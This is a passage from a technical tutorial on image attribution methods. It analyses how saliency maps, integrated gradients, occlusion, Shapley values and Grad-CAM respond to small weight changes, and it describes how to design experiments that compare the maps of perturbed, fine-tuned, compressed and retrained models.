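| LRP, ε-rule with bias counted, ReLU networks | Identical | Can differ | Equals gradient times input, ignoring ε |
| LRP, ε-rule with bias left out | Can differ | Can differ | Networks $f$ and $g$ |
| AttnLRP | Can differ | Can differ | Grouping of products |
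| CAM | Can differ | Can differ | Constant added before or after averaging |
| Grad-CAM and HiResCAM | Can differ | Can differ | Both survive reordering and rescaling of channels, but not folding or moved feature maps |

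## What a small change in weights can do to each kind of map

Implementation invariance requires identical maps only when two models give the same output for every input. The developers of the fine-tuned X-ray classifier would also want models with nearly equal outputs to get nearly equal maps.

### An approximate version of the axiom

Let $F$ and $G$ be two models' scores for the same class. An attribution method $\phi$ meets the approximate requirement if there is a constant $C$, the same for all pairs of models, such that

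$$|F(z)-G(z)|\le e\ \text{ for every input } z\quad\Longrightarrow\quad|\phi_i(F,x)-\phi_i(G,x)|\le C\,e$$

for every image $x$ and every pixel or region $i$. Setting $e=0$ gives back the original axiom, so a method that violates the axiom, such as DeepLIFT, can't meet the approximate requirement either. But a method can satisfy the axiom and still fail here.

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, study how removal-based attributions change when the model changes, and also measure the distance between two models by the largest gap in their outputs. Most stability conditions in the literature instead concern one model and two inputs. For example, the Lipschitz axiom in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* limits how far the attributions can move when the input moves. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022) comes closer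 with Relative Output Stability, which divides the relative change in an explanation by the change in the logits, but there too the logits change because the input does. Passing such a test is little evidence that an explanation will stay the same after retraining. A linear model's gradient is the same for every image, so it is perfectly stable when the input changes, but retraining can change it.

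The requirement is about outputs, but a tester often knows only that two models have similar weights. Networks consist of continuous operations, so a small enough change in weights produces a small change in the output for any given image. A tester can therefore ask both whether a method's maps stay close when the outputs are close and whether they stay close when the weights are close, and the two answers differ for Grad-CAM.

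### Gradients jump where a ReLU bends

Take the model $\mathrm{ReLU}(wx-1)$, with a single pixel $x$ between 0 and 1, and compute its gradient at $x=1$.

| Weight $w$ | Output | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.001 | 0.001 | 1.001 |

The outputs differ by at most 0.001 for any pixel value in this range, so $C$ would have to be at least 1,001. With weights of 0.999999 and 1.000001, it would have to be about a million. No constant is large enough, so input gradients fail the requirement.

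The jump occurs because the weight crosses the value at which the unit switches on. In a network with one hidden layer, $F(x)=\sum_k v_k\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_k\cdot x+b_k)$, the gradient is the sum of $v_kw_k$ over the active units. A small change in weights alters each term a little, but a unit that switches on or off adds or removes a whole term, which would be hard to see in a saliency map if the sum has thousands of terms.

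Depth makes this worse. The gradient of a deep network adds up contributions from all routes between a pixel and the logit, and a route contributes only if every ReLU along it is active. If each active ReLU has a 99% chance of staying active after the weights change, about 86% of the active routes through 15 ReLUs stay active, but only 61% of those through 50. This estimate is rough because real units don't switch independently and many modern networks have shortcuts around layers.

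Smooth functions can also have nearly equal outputs but different slopes. Let $F(x)=x$ and $G(x)=x+0.001\sin(1000x)$. Their outputs never differ by more than 0.001, but at $x=0$ the slope of $F$ is 1 and the slope of $G$ is $1+\cos 0=2$. The sine term is small, but it oscillates quickly enough to change the slope substantially. If the added term is instead $e\sin(x/e^2)$ with $e>0$, the slopes at zero differ by $1/e$, which grows without limit as $e$ approaches 0 and the outputs converge.

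A tester who has checked only that two models predict the same labels knows even less. In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) take any two-class classifier and an unrelated function $g$ that is bounded, continuous and piecewise differentiable. They construct a second classifier that gives each input the same label as the first but has the gradients of $g$, except in an arbitrarily thin strip around the decision boundary. They add a constant to $g$ in each region so that its sign matches the label there, which leaves the gradients unchanged.

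### How curvature limits the damage

Both counterexamples bend sharply, one at a corner and the other in a fast ripple. A short derivation shows that limiting how sharply a function bends limits the difference between the gradients.

Suppose that the slope of each model, in whatever direction one moves, changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance. Let $D=F-G$, and let $s$ be the slope of $D$ at the image in its steepest direction. Moving a distance $t$ forwards in that direction raises $D$ by at least $st-Kt^2$, and moving the same distance backwards lowers it by at least as much. The two end points therefore differ by at least $2st-2Kt^2$. But $D$ always lies between $-e$ and $e$, so they can't differ by more than $2e$. Hence $s\le e/t+Kt$, and choosing $t=\sqrt{e/K}$ gives

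$$\|\nabla F(x)-\nabla G(x)\|\le 2\sqrt{eK}.$$

For an output gap of 0.001 and $K=1$, the gradients differ by at most 0.063. The ripple above has a curvature of up to 1,000, which raises the bound to 2, and the gradients actually differed by 1. The bound scales with the square root of the output gap, so the output gap must shrink by a factor of four to halve the bound. Even with limited curvature, gradients don't meet the requirement with a fixed $C$, but they do converge when the outputs converge.

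Curvature also determines how gradients respond to the weights. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, analyse a single-layer model $H(w\cdot x)$, whose gradient is $H'(w\cdot x)\,w$. When the input moves, the gradient changes by at most the distance moved times $\sup|H''|\,\|w\|^2$. The same reasoning gives a bound for a change of weights from $w$ to $w'$, which is not in their paper:

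$$\big(\sup|H''|\,\|w\|\,\|x\|+\sup|H'|\big)\,\|w'-w\|.$$

For a ReLU, $H''$ is infinite at the bend, so the bound sets no limit. Softplus, $\frac1\beta\ln(1+\exp(\beta z))$, is a rounded ReLU whose second derivative never exceeds $\beta/4$. If softplus with $\beta=10$ replaces the ReLU in the first example, moving $w$ from 0.999 to 1.001 still changes the output by about 0.001, but the gradient moves only from 0.497 to 0.503. With $\beta=10{,}000$, the bend is so sharp that the gradient again goes from almost 0 to about 1.

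Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) prove a curvature bound for deep, fully connected networks in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*. It multiplies the sizes of the layers' weights, many of them squared, by the largest first and second derivatives of the activation function. The bound is loose. Doubling all the weights of a ten-layer network multiplies the bound's largest term by about a million. The bound also becomes infinite as softplus approaches ReLU. Dombrowski and colleagues derive a separate bound for ReLU networks that depends only on the weights, but such a bound can at best limit the size of a jump.

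These papers aim to protect maps from altered images, not altered models. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) relates the problem to the surface formed by inputs that share the same output value. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, so its direction changes quickly where the surface curves strongly. The surface is specific to one model, and a map that is stable under noise doesn't necessarily follow the model's outputs closely. Bhusal and colleagues found this with adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to mislead it. Saliency maps became more stable under random noise, but their Relative Output Stability, where lower is better, worsened from 2.33 to 2.55 on CIFAR-10 and from 11.03 to 13.12 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing.

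SmoothGrad gets by without any limit on curvature. With infinitely many noisy copies, it equals the gradient of a blurred version of the model. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, the gradient of the blurred difference between two models is

$$\frac1\sigma\,\mathbb E\big[z\,D(x+\sigma z)\big],$$

where $z$ is standard Gaussian noise. Since $|D|$ never exceeds $e$ and a standard normal variable has an average size of about 0.8, no score can move by more than $0.8e/\sigma$. So SmoothGrad meets the approximate requirement with $C=0.8/\sigma$. For the ripple and $\sigma=0.1$, the gap of 1 practically vanishes. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) has a related result for changes of input, where the constant also shrinks as $\sigma$ grows. Software averages a finite number of copies, though, and each of those gradients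 can still jump.

### Integrated gradients can move credit between pixels

Integrated gradients also average, but only along one line, and a model can change steeply to the side of that line. Take $F=x_1+x_2$, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), and add a ripple:

$$G=x_1+x_2+e\sin\!\Big(\frac{x_1-x_2}{e}\Big).$$

The outputs of $F$ and $G$ differ by at most $e$. Along the whole path, $x_1=x_2$, so the sine term is zero, but its slope is +1 with respect to $x_1$ and −1 with respect to $x_2$. The scores are therefore (1, 1) for $F$ and (2, 0) for $G$, so the second pixel's entire score moves to the first, however small $e$ is.

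Completeness constrains only the sum of the scores, so it doesn't prevent this. The two sums can differ by at most $2e$, and here both are 2. With a single pixel, the sum would be that pixel's score, and integrated gradients would pass the test.

A single ReLU can have the same effect as the sine. If we add $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2+b)$ to $F$ and move $b$ from −0.001 to 0.001, the outputs change by at most 0.002, but the unit switches from inactive to active at every point on the path, and the scores change from (1, 1) to (2, 0).

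Integrated gradients fail the requirement only when the path happens to line up with the bend, which is unlikely. More often the path crosses the bend, and a small change in weights only moves the crossing slightly. If a unit switches on 50% of the way along the path before the change and 50.1% afterwards, its contribution to the average shrinks by 0.2%. In the one-pixel example, integrated gradients with baseline 0 give scores of 0 and 0.001, whereas the plain gradient jumps to 1. Integrated gradients should therefore usually vary less than plain gradients, even though they fail the requirement in the worst case.

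### Why occlusion and Shapley values pass

Occlusion scores a region by $F(x)-F(x_R)$, where $x_R$ is the image with region $R$ covered. For two models, the scores differ by

$$\big|[F(x)-G(x)]-[F(x_R)-G(x_R)]\big|\le e+e=2e.$$

The requirement holds with $C=2$, and neither slopes nor curvature come into it.

Shapley values extend this idea to combinations of regions. To score a region, the method compares the output with and without it for every possible selection of the other regions, then takes a weighted average of the differences. Each difference changes by at most $2e$, by the argument above. The weights are positive and add up to one, so the exact Shapley value also changes by at most $2e$. The same bound holds for an estimate that averages such differences over a sample of selections, provided both models get the same sample.

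Lin and colleagues prove a corresponding bound for the whole list of scores. If an image has $d$ regions, the Euclidean distance between two models' scores is at most $2\sqrt d\,e$. For a 14 by 14 grid of patches and an output gap $e$ of 0.001, the bound is 0.028. They conclude that attributions of this kind should stay similar when a model is compressed accurately, but acknowledge that their bounds are often far too cautious.

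"Every input" includes covered images, which look unlike anything in the training data, and two models that agree on real photographs may disagree on them. Lin and colleagues built an example from two logistic regressions, simple classifiers that weight and add their inputs. The coefficients were 5, 0, 3 and 1 in the first model and 0, 5, 3 and 1 in the second. The first two inputs were always equal in the data, so the models made identical predictions. But replacing the first input with zero affects only the first model, and the two models' Shapley values were very different. When they instead filled in missing inputs with values that were realistic given the remaining ones, the difference nearly vanished.

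They therefore distinguish weak implementation invariance, which guarantees equal attributions only if the models agree on all inputs, from a strong form, which guarantees them if the models agree on realistic inputs. The strong form is hard to achieve for photographs because it requires a good model of what might plausibly be behind the patch. An easier precaution is to measure the difference between the models' outputs on the covered images, since these are the only inputs used in the scores.

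### Grad-CAM when the classifier head is simple

Grad-CAM can't meet the approximate requirement, because some exact rewrites change its map but not the model's outputs. But how its map changes when the weights change slightly depends on the classifier head (the layers between the chosen feature maps and the logit).

With global average pooling followed by a single linear layer, the logit is

$$y^c=b^c+\sum_k w_k^c\,\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}^k.$$

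The gradient is $w_k^c/Z$ at every position of $A^k$, so the channel weights are just the last layer's weights, apart from a common factor that, as Selvaraju and colleagues note, disappears when software rescales the map. The map is

$$L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac1Z\sum_k w_k^cA^k\Big).$$

This Grad-CAM heatmap depends on the outputs of earlier ReLUs but not on their slopes, which can jump. Those outputs and the last-layer weights change continuously with the network's weights, and the final ReLU never enlarges a difference. In the one-pixel example, a feature map equal to $\mathrm{ReLU}(wx-1)$ would go from 0 to 0.001, and so would its contribution to the heatmap if its last-layer weight were 1.

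A slightly larger case uses the two feature maps from the first Grad-CAM example, with last-layer weights of 2 and −1. Dividing by $Z=4$ gives the same channel weights as before, 0.5 and −0.25, and the map has the values 2, 0, 0.5 and 0. Changing the last-layer weights to 2.02 and −0.99 changes the map's values to 2.02, 0, 0.515 and 0. After rescaling, the third value rises from 0.25 to 0.255 and the others don't change.

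All this holds only for networks with similar weights. Two training runs can produce networks with similar outputs but very different weights, and continuity then doesn't guarantee that their maps will be similar.

### Nearly blank maps

Rescaling can undo this stability. Suppose a map has values of 0.001 and −0.001 at two positions before the final ReLU. After the ReLU and division by the maximum, the display shows (1, 0). If a small change in weights swaps the signs, each value changes by only 0.002, but the display becomes (0, 1) and the bright spot moves to the other position.

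If no value in a heatmap changes by more than $\delta$ and the original maximum is $m$, no displayed value changes by more than $2\delta/m$. For $\delta=0.001$, this limit is 0.001 when the maximum is 2, but it rises to 1, the full range of brightness, when the maximum is 0.002.

With a simple head, a class whose logit is high after subtracting its bias can't have a nearly blank map. The map's average before the ReLU is $(y^c-b^c)/Z$, and its maximum can't be below that average. Maps for runner-up classes can still be nearly blank, as can the predicted class's map if all the logits are low.

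Vanishing gradients are another cause. Switching from probabilities to logits helps if softmax causes them, but Lucas, Lerma and colleagues (2022) point out in *RSI-Grad-CAM* that the problem can affect any layer. A tester should record each map's maximum value before scaling, because the displayed image doesn't show it.

### Grad-CAM when the head is deeper

The older VGG networks have fully connected layers with ReLUs between the last feature maps and the logit. Grad-CAM differentiates through these ReLUs, so the jumps return.

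Suppose there are two positions and two channels, with $A^1=(2,0)$ and $A^2=(0,2)$. Both averages, $m_1$ and $m_2$, are 1. Let the head compute $y=m_1+\mathrm{ReLU}(wm_2-1)$.

| Weight $w$ | Logit | Channel weights | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 1 | 0.5, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1.001 | 1.001 | 0.5, 0.5005 | 1, 1.001 |

The second position goes from black to the brightest in the map, even though the logit barely changes and the feature maps stay the same. This map wasn't nearly blank, so the change comes from the head rather than the rescaling.

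Jumps should still be rarer in Grad-CAM than in a saliency map of the same network. In VGG16, a route from the pixels to the logit passes through 15 ReLUs, but a route from the last feature maps passes through only two. By the rough estimate above, 98% of the shorter routes survive, compared with 86% of the longer ones. Grad-CAM then averages over positions, which shrinks any remaining jumps. Applying it to an earlier layer puts more ReLUs on each route, which should make it behave more like a saliency map.

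The experiment in *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (November 2026) fits this account, although it varied the images and not the weights. Grad-CAM was far more sensitive to small input changes on VGG16 than on ResNet50, which has the simple head described above, and it was least sensitive on ConvNeXt-t, a more recent design. The head may not be the reason, because the three networks differ in many other ways. For VGG16 and ResNet50, the average sensitivity also rose strongly as the models became more accurate.

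### Predictions for experiments

A tester can check much of this by changing a model's weights by a random amount, comparing the maps from before and after, and repeating the test with a change 100 times smaller.

In a ReLU network, the number of units close enough to zero to switch on or off is roughly proportional to the size of the weight change. If these units contribute terms in unrelated directions, the length of their sum grows with the square root of their number. Making the weight change a hundred times smaller should then reduce the differences between saliency maps only about tenfold, compared with about a hundredfold for methods without jumps.

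| Method | Meets the approximate requirement? | Expected fall in map differences |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradients, ReLU network | No | About 10-fold |
| Input gradients, smooth activations | No | About 100-fold once the change is small compared with the rounding of the corners |
| Integrated gradients | No | About 100-fold, unless the path runs along a bend |
| Occlusion, exact Shapley values | Yes, $C=2$ | About 100-fold |
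| Grad-CAM, simple head | No | About 100-fold, unless the map is nearly blank |
| Grad-CAM, head with ReLUs | No | Between 10-fold and 100-fold |

These estimates apply to unscaled maps and typical images. When very few units switch, most images will show no jump and a few will show a large one, so an average over images can hide what happens to individual maps.

For fine-tuned or compressed copies of a network with a simple head, Grad-CAM maps should change less than saliency maps, with integrated gradients in between. Grad-CAM's advantage should shrink for VGG, for earlier layers and for classes with low logits. The theory can't be used to predict how similar Grad-CAM maps will be for networks trained from different random starts. If such networks produce similar heatmaps, the similarity must have another cause, such as both having learned to respond to the same objects in the same places.

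## Making the pairs of models to compare

Testing these predictions requires pairs of models that differ in a known way and by a known amount. It makes sense to start with pairs whose maps should match, because a mismatch there usually means a fault in the setup. Later pairs can differ more, up to two networks trained separately from scratch.

| The original model and… | What the comparison isolates |
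|---|---|
| Itself, run again | Randomness in the method or the software |
| An exact rewrite | Rounding error and failures of implementation invariance |
| A copy with noise on the weights | Sensitivity to a small change in no particular direction |
| A neighbouring training checkpoint | Ordinary drift late in training |
| A fine-tuned copy | Adaptation to new data or a new task |
| A copy with reduced numerical precision | Rounding of the weights |
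| A pruned copy | Removal of weights |
| A distilled copy | Similar outputs without similar weights |
| A network retrained from a new seed | The randomness of training |

### Reruns and exact rewrites

Young, Booth and colleagues (2019), in *Deep neural network or dermatologist?*, ran two attribution methods twice on the same skin cancer classifier. The two Grad-CAM maps were identical, scoring 1 on SSIM, a measure of image similarity. Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values from random samples, averaged only 0.92, so a Kernel SHAP score of 0.92 between two different models would not be evidence of a difference. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, show the same problem for LIME, another sampling method, whose map changes with the random seed. Saliency maps and Grad-CAM have no random step, so a rerun should reproduce them except for the last digits, which can vary on a GPU.

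The next pairs come from exact rewrites, which reorder channels, rescale channels or fold batch normalisation. The tester should first check that the logits match, because a mismatch means the rewrite has a mistake in it. In networks with batch normalisation, one easy mistake is to reorder the channels without also reordering the normalisation layer's stored means, variances, scales and shifts. Another is to rescale a channel by multiplying the weights of the convolution before the normalisation layer, which makes the stored statistics wrong. The tester should multiply the normalisation layer's scale and shift instead.

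Even a correct rewrite causes rounding error, because computers round after each addition and reordering the channels changes the order of the additions. Rescaling by 2 is an exception. Binary arithmetic doubles and halves numbers exactly, so the maps should agree digit for digit. For the other rewrites, the tester can repeat the comparison in double precision, which stores about 16 digits instead of 7. This greatly shrinks differences caused by rounding but not genuine ones. Rounding occasionally pushes a ReLU's input across zero and visibly changes a saliency map, but this is much rarer in double precision.

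Saliency maps should pass all three rewrites, and Grad-CAM should too if it reads the feature maps after the normalisation and ReLU.

### Adding noise to the weights

Weight noise gives the tester direct control over the distance between two models. For layer $\ell$, with $n_\ell$ weights $W_\ell$, the noisy weights are

$$W_\ell'=W_\ell+\sigma\,\frac{\|W_\ell\|}{\sqrt{n_\ell}}\,\varepsilon_\ell .$$

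Here $\|W_\ell\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and $\varepsilon_\ell$ contains an independent standard Gaussian sample for each weight. The fraction is the typical size of a weight in that layer. If it is 0.05 and $\sigma=0.01$, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.0005, and the layer's weight vector moves by about 1% of its length. Without this scaling, noise that hardly affects one layer could be much larger than the weights in another.

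*NoiseGrad* (Bykov, Hedström and colleagues, 2021) instead multiplies every weight by a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation $\sigma$. This changes a layer by the same amount on average as the layer-based formula, but large weights receive most of the noise and zero weights stay at zero, which suits pruned networks. It also has the same effect on a network and on a copy with rescaled channels, unlike the layer-based formula. If rescaling has made one channel's outgoing weights a thousand times smaller, noise sized for the rest of the layer can be far larger than those weights. A tester using the layer-based formula should therefore add the noise to the network as trained, not to a rescaled copy.

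In either case it is safer to leave the stored batch normalisation statistics unchanged, because noise could make a variance negative and the network would then return no valid output.

Several noisy copies are better than one, because a single random direction may be unusually harmless or harmful. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) used five draws in its main experiments, and Bykov and colleagues found ten sufficient for averaging maps. It also helps to use the same random draw $\varepsilon$ at every noise level, so that the levels differ only in the size of the change.

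### Choosing the noise levels

Noise with the same $\sigma$ may barely affect one network but ruin another, so Hedström and colleagues define a minor change by its effect on the model. For classifiers, they count a change as minor if the predicted label stays the same, even though that label's probability could fall from 0.99 to 0.51. They give 0.001 as an example of a minor noise level and 2.0 as a disruptive one.

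Bykov and colleagues use accuracy. They choose $\sigma$ so that the relative accuracy drop,

$$1-\frac{\mathrm{ACC}(\sigma)-\mathrm{ACC}(\infty)}{\mathrm{ACC}(0)-\mathrm{ACC}(\infty)},$$

is about 5%, where $\mathrm{ACC}(\infty)$ is the accuracy of guessing. For a ten-class model with 90% accuracy, this means a fall to 86%. Their aim was to improve maps by averaging over noisy models, some of which should nearly change their prediction. That is too much noise for a near pair, because a fall of four points means that at least 4% of the labels have changed.

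Two measures of the outputs work better. One is the share of images on which models $F$ and $G$ predict the same label, and the other is the mean change in the probability of the explained class $c_n$:

$$\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N\mathbf 1\big[\hat y_F(x_n)=\hat y_G(x_n)\big],\qquad \frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N\big|P_F(c_n\mid x_n)-P_G(c_n\mid x_n)\big| .$$

The second measure detects even changes too small to alter any label. Both measures apply to every pair in the catalogue, so a tester can find the noise level that changes the probabilities as much as fine-tuning did and compare the maps at that level.

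### Pairs from training and compression

Adding random noise to the weights is artificial, whereas training moves them in directions that matter for the task. The mildest realistic change is between neighbouring checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved close together in one training run. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) found in *Deep Ensembles* that checkpoints from one run were largely similar in weights and predictions. Late checkpoints are preferable because early in training the network is still learning which features to use.

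In their chest X-ray comparison, Elangovan and Ting paired the models from epochs 8 and 19 to maximise the contrast, an epoch being one pass through the training data. Training updated only the new final layers up to epoch 10 and then unfroze earlier ones, so each pair compares a model before and after fine-tuning rather than two neighbouring checkpoints. The models' AUC, which measures how well the scores separate the classes, also rose from about 0.97 to at least 0.99.

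A tester can split fine-tuning into the same two stages. While the convolutional layers are frozen, the feature maps can't change, so any change in Grad-CAM comes from the channel weights. Once those layers are trained too, both the feature maps and the channel weights can change. By training a control copy on the old data for the same length of time, the tester can separate the effect of the new data from the effect of more training.

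To reduce precision, software rounds each weight to one of a limited set of values (256 for 8 bits). If a layer's weights run from −0.5 to 0.5, these values are 0.004 apart and no weight moves by more than 0.002. For a typical weight size of 0.05, this error is about as large as noise with $\sigma=0.02$, so the two are natural to compare. The tester should round only the weights and calculate in ordinary precision. Rounding the activations too introduces a step function with zero slope almost everywhere, so the gradients either vanish or depend on a substitute slope that the software supplies.

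Pruning sets some weights to zero, usually the smallest, and developers often train the network further to recover its accuracy. Comparing the maps before and after this extra training separates its effect from that of pruning. Distillation trains a new network, the student, to reproduce the probabilities of an existing one. Comparing the two networks tests whether maps agree when the outputs are close but the weights are unrelated. The tester still has to measure how close the outputs are. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, distilled students from pairs of teachers in separate runs, and the students still disagreed with one another on 12.9% of images in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

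### Why a new seed is not a small change

Retraining from a new random seed changes the weights a lot, even though the architecture, the data and the accuracy stay the same. Fort and colleagues found that the weights from two random starts were "essentially orthogonal", meaning at right angles to each other. If two such weight vectors have equal length, the distance between them is 1.41 times that length, about 140 times as far as noise with $\sigma=0.01$ would move either of them.

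Some of this distance arises only because the two networks store their channels in different orders. Researchers can reorder the channels of one network to match the other, and *BUMP* (2026) calls the resulting pairs "aligned" and the untreated ones "naïve". To check whether two networks $A$ and $B$ then lie in the same region, they move in a straight line from one set of weights to the other and compute the loss barrier,

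$$\max_{0\le\lambda\le1}\mathcal L\big((1-\lambda)A+\lambda B\big)-\tfrac12\big(\mathcal L(A)+\mathcal L(B)\big),$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the loss, the error measure that training minimises. Earlier work that *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) builds on achieved barriers near zero for wide networks after such reordering.

Reordering channels leaves both kinds of map unchanged, so aligning two retrained networks can't make their maps more similar, but it does give a fairer measure of the distance between their weights. A low barrier between two models doesn't show that their weights are close. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf, 2025) reports simple networks with nearly orthogonal weights and no barrier, and deep networks with similar weights and a clear barrier.

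A seed also controls several things at once. Apicella and colleagues separate them by varying only the starting weights, only the order of the data or only dropout (the random switching-off of units during training), with the other seeds fixed. Bhojanapalli and colleagues ran a similar comparison on CIFAR-10 but did not include dropout as a factor. When everything varied, two networks trained on CPUs disagreed on 8.0% of test images. Sharing only the starting weights reduced this to 5.7%, sharing only the data order left it at 7.9%, and sharing both brought it to zero. On GPUs, networks that shared both still disagreed on 3.7% of images, because GPU arithmetic isn't exactly repeatable and the weights diverged within 100 training steps. Retraining on a GPU with the same seed therefore doesn't reproduce the model exactly, and a tester who needs the identical model has to save its weights.

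### Why equal accuracy is too weak a match

Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained ImageNet networks in separate runs, and all of them reached about 76% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. Pairs of these networks disagreed on an average of 15.2% of images. The disagreement rate was 5.9% among images that a network classified correctly and 44.8% among those it got wrong.

*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) uses the term "negative flip" for one part of this disagreement, an image that the old model classifies correctly and the new one gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. The change in accuracy equals the share of positive flips minus the share of negative flips, so equal accuracy means only that the two shares are equal.

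*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) gives a rule of thumb that independently trained models disagree about as often as they err. This fits the CIFAR-10 results of Bhojanapalli and colleagues (6.0% errors, 5.7% disagreement) but not their ImageNet results (24% errors, 15.2% disagreement), so it is better to measure disagreement than to infer it from the error rate.

Two models can disagree even when both are confident. Two of Young and colleagues' skin cancer models had the same AUC of 85%, but for one image, the first predicted melanoma with a confidence of 0.999 and the second predicted a harmless mole with a confidence of 0.996. If each map explains its own model's prediction, the comparison is between a map for "melanoma" and a map for "mole".

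### Settings to hold fixed

Before comparing maps, the tester should write down every setting that affects them and use the same ones for both models.

| Setting | What happens if it differs |
|---|---|
| Target class | The maps explain different decisions |
| Layer read by Grad-CAM | The heatmaps come from different feature maps |
| Logit or probability | A term common to all classes affects only one of the maps |
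| Preprocessing | The models receive different numbers for the same image |
| Evaluation mode | In training mode, dropout is random and batch normalisation depends on the other images in the batch |
| Normalisation of the map | The brightness changes, and sometimes the shape |
| The method's own seed and parameters | The map changes even for one model |

It is easy to change the target class by mistake when comparing two models, because much software explains the top prediction by default. Suppose a network has two feature maps over two positions, (2, 0) and (0, 2), which both average 1. The cat logit is 1.01 times the first average, and the dog logit is 1.00 times the second. The network predicts "cat", and Grad-CAM highlights the first position. If noise lowers the cat weight from 1.01 to 0.99, the prediction becomes "dog" and the default heatmap moves to the second position. The scaled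 heatmap for "cat" is (1, 0) with either weight.

Errors in the choice of layer usually come from a hook, a piece of code that copies a layer's activations as the image passes through. In a ResNet, the last block adds the output of its final convolution to a shortcut from earlier in the network and then applies a ReLU. If one channel has a convolution output of (−2, 1) at two positions, a shortcut of (5, 1) and a positive channel weight, the block's output after the ReLU is (3, 2), and Grad-CAM gives (1, 0.67) after scaling. A hook on the convolution gives (0, 1) instead. The bright spot therefore moves if the hook is on the block in one model and on the convolution in the other, even if the models are identical. Running an unchanged copy of the first model through the second model's code would reveal this error, which wouldn't show up in a rerun with the same code.

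The opposite mistake, wrongly finding that the maps are stable, needs a different check. If the code accidentally explains the original model twice, every pair gets a perfect score. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) describes a control that replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top down. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed in that experiment, but maps from another method, Guided Backpropagation, did not. If a saliency or Grad-CAM map stays the same after all the weights are randomised, the code is probably at fault.

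### Which images to keep

Many comparisons keep only images that all the models classify correctly, so that every map explains the same, correct decision. Bansal and colleagues used 1,735 ImageNet images that all four of their models classified correctly. Elangovan and Ting kept the 2,430 of 3,354 X-rays (72.5%) that three architectures all classified correctly at both epochs. Apicella and colleagues used a looser rule, keeping every image for which the two models predicted the same class, even if that class was wrong.

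The filter favours easy images. In the ImageNet example, two networks are both right on about 72% of images (76% × 0.941). The filter removes the other 28%, including every image on which the networks disagree, and these make up more than half of the images removed. The maps of the images it keeps probably look more stable than those of the full set. Each additional model shrinks the set further, and some classes may lose more images than others. Elangovan and Ting weight their results by inverse class frequency so that more common findings don't outweigh tuberculosis, which makes up 4.2% of the images, but this can't restore the difficult cases within each class.

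With a fixed target class, the maps are comparable even when the predictions differ, so the tester can report results with and without the filter, along with the share of images it removed. The filtered set should be the same for all noise levels. Otherwise, the filter removes the most difficult images at the strongest noise level, and the maps may seem to become more stable as noise increases.

### A full design

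Suppose a hospital wants to test saliency maps and Grad-CAM on a ResNet-50 that takes 224-by-224-pixel images. It randomly selects 500 test images that the model classifies correctly and uses each image's correct class as the target.

1. Both methods run on all 500 images, which gives 1,000 maps, and then again, which gives 1,000 more that should match them.
2. Three exact rewrites give 3,000 maps. The test continues only if any differences are as small as rounding error.
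3. A copy with random weights gives 1,000 maps that should look different.
4. A pilot on other images sets four noise levels. The hospital raises $\sigma$ until about 1% of the labels change, takes that as the top level and divides by ten for each lower one.
5. Ten draws at each level produce 40 noisy networks and 500 × 4 × 10 × 2 = 40,000 perturbed maps.

The pilot might give results like these invented ones:

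| Noise level $\sigma$ | Labels unchanged | Mean change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 99.0% | 0.02 |
| 0.003 | 99.9% | 0.002 |
| 0.0003 | 100% | 0.0002 |
| 0.00003 | 100% | 0.00002 |

The two lowest levels can be told apart by the probabilities but not by the labels. The levels 0.03 and 0.0003 differ by a factor of 100, which the test of the square-root prediction for saliency maps requires. Differences at the lowest level should still be well above the rounding error from step 2. If they aren't, the calculation needs double precision.

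At the top level, each draw changes the label of about 5 of the 500 images, so ten draws change at most about 50. Keeping only the images that stay correct in every draw therefore leaves at least about 450.

One backward pass gives the gradients for both methods, so the noisy networks need 20,000 passes. These take under four minutes at 100 images per second. The unscaled saliency maps, with one number per pixel, take up about 4 gigabytes, and the 7 by 7 Grad-CAM maps take up about 4 megabytes.

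Each method has 5,000 comparisons per noise level, but they aren't independent, because they come from only ten noisy networks. A simple remedy is to average over the images for each network and use the ten averages. If their standard deviation is 0.02, the standard error due to the random noise is 0.02/√10, or about 0.006.

*Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) forms 45 pairs from ten retrained models. Each model appears in nine pairs, so one unusual model can affect a fifth of the comparisons.

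## Measuring how far two maps differ

The hospital's experiment produces 40,000 perturbed maps, too many to compare by eye. The tester needs a metric for how much the maps in each pair differ, and the choice of metric can determine the result.

### Five measures and one pair of maps

Write the two maps as lists of values, $a_1,\dots,a_n$ and $b_1,\dots,b_n$, with means $\bar a$ and $\bar b$. Pearson correlation measures how close the maps are to a straight-line relationship:

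$$r=\frac{\sum_i(a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i(a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i(b_i-\bar b)^2}}.$$

Spearman correlation applies the same formula to the ranks of the values, from dimmest to brightest. Both run from −1 to 1.

Structural similarity, or SSIM, compares the maps in small windows and averages the results. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, give a formula for one window that multiplies a term for brightness by a term for pattern:

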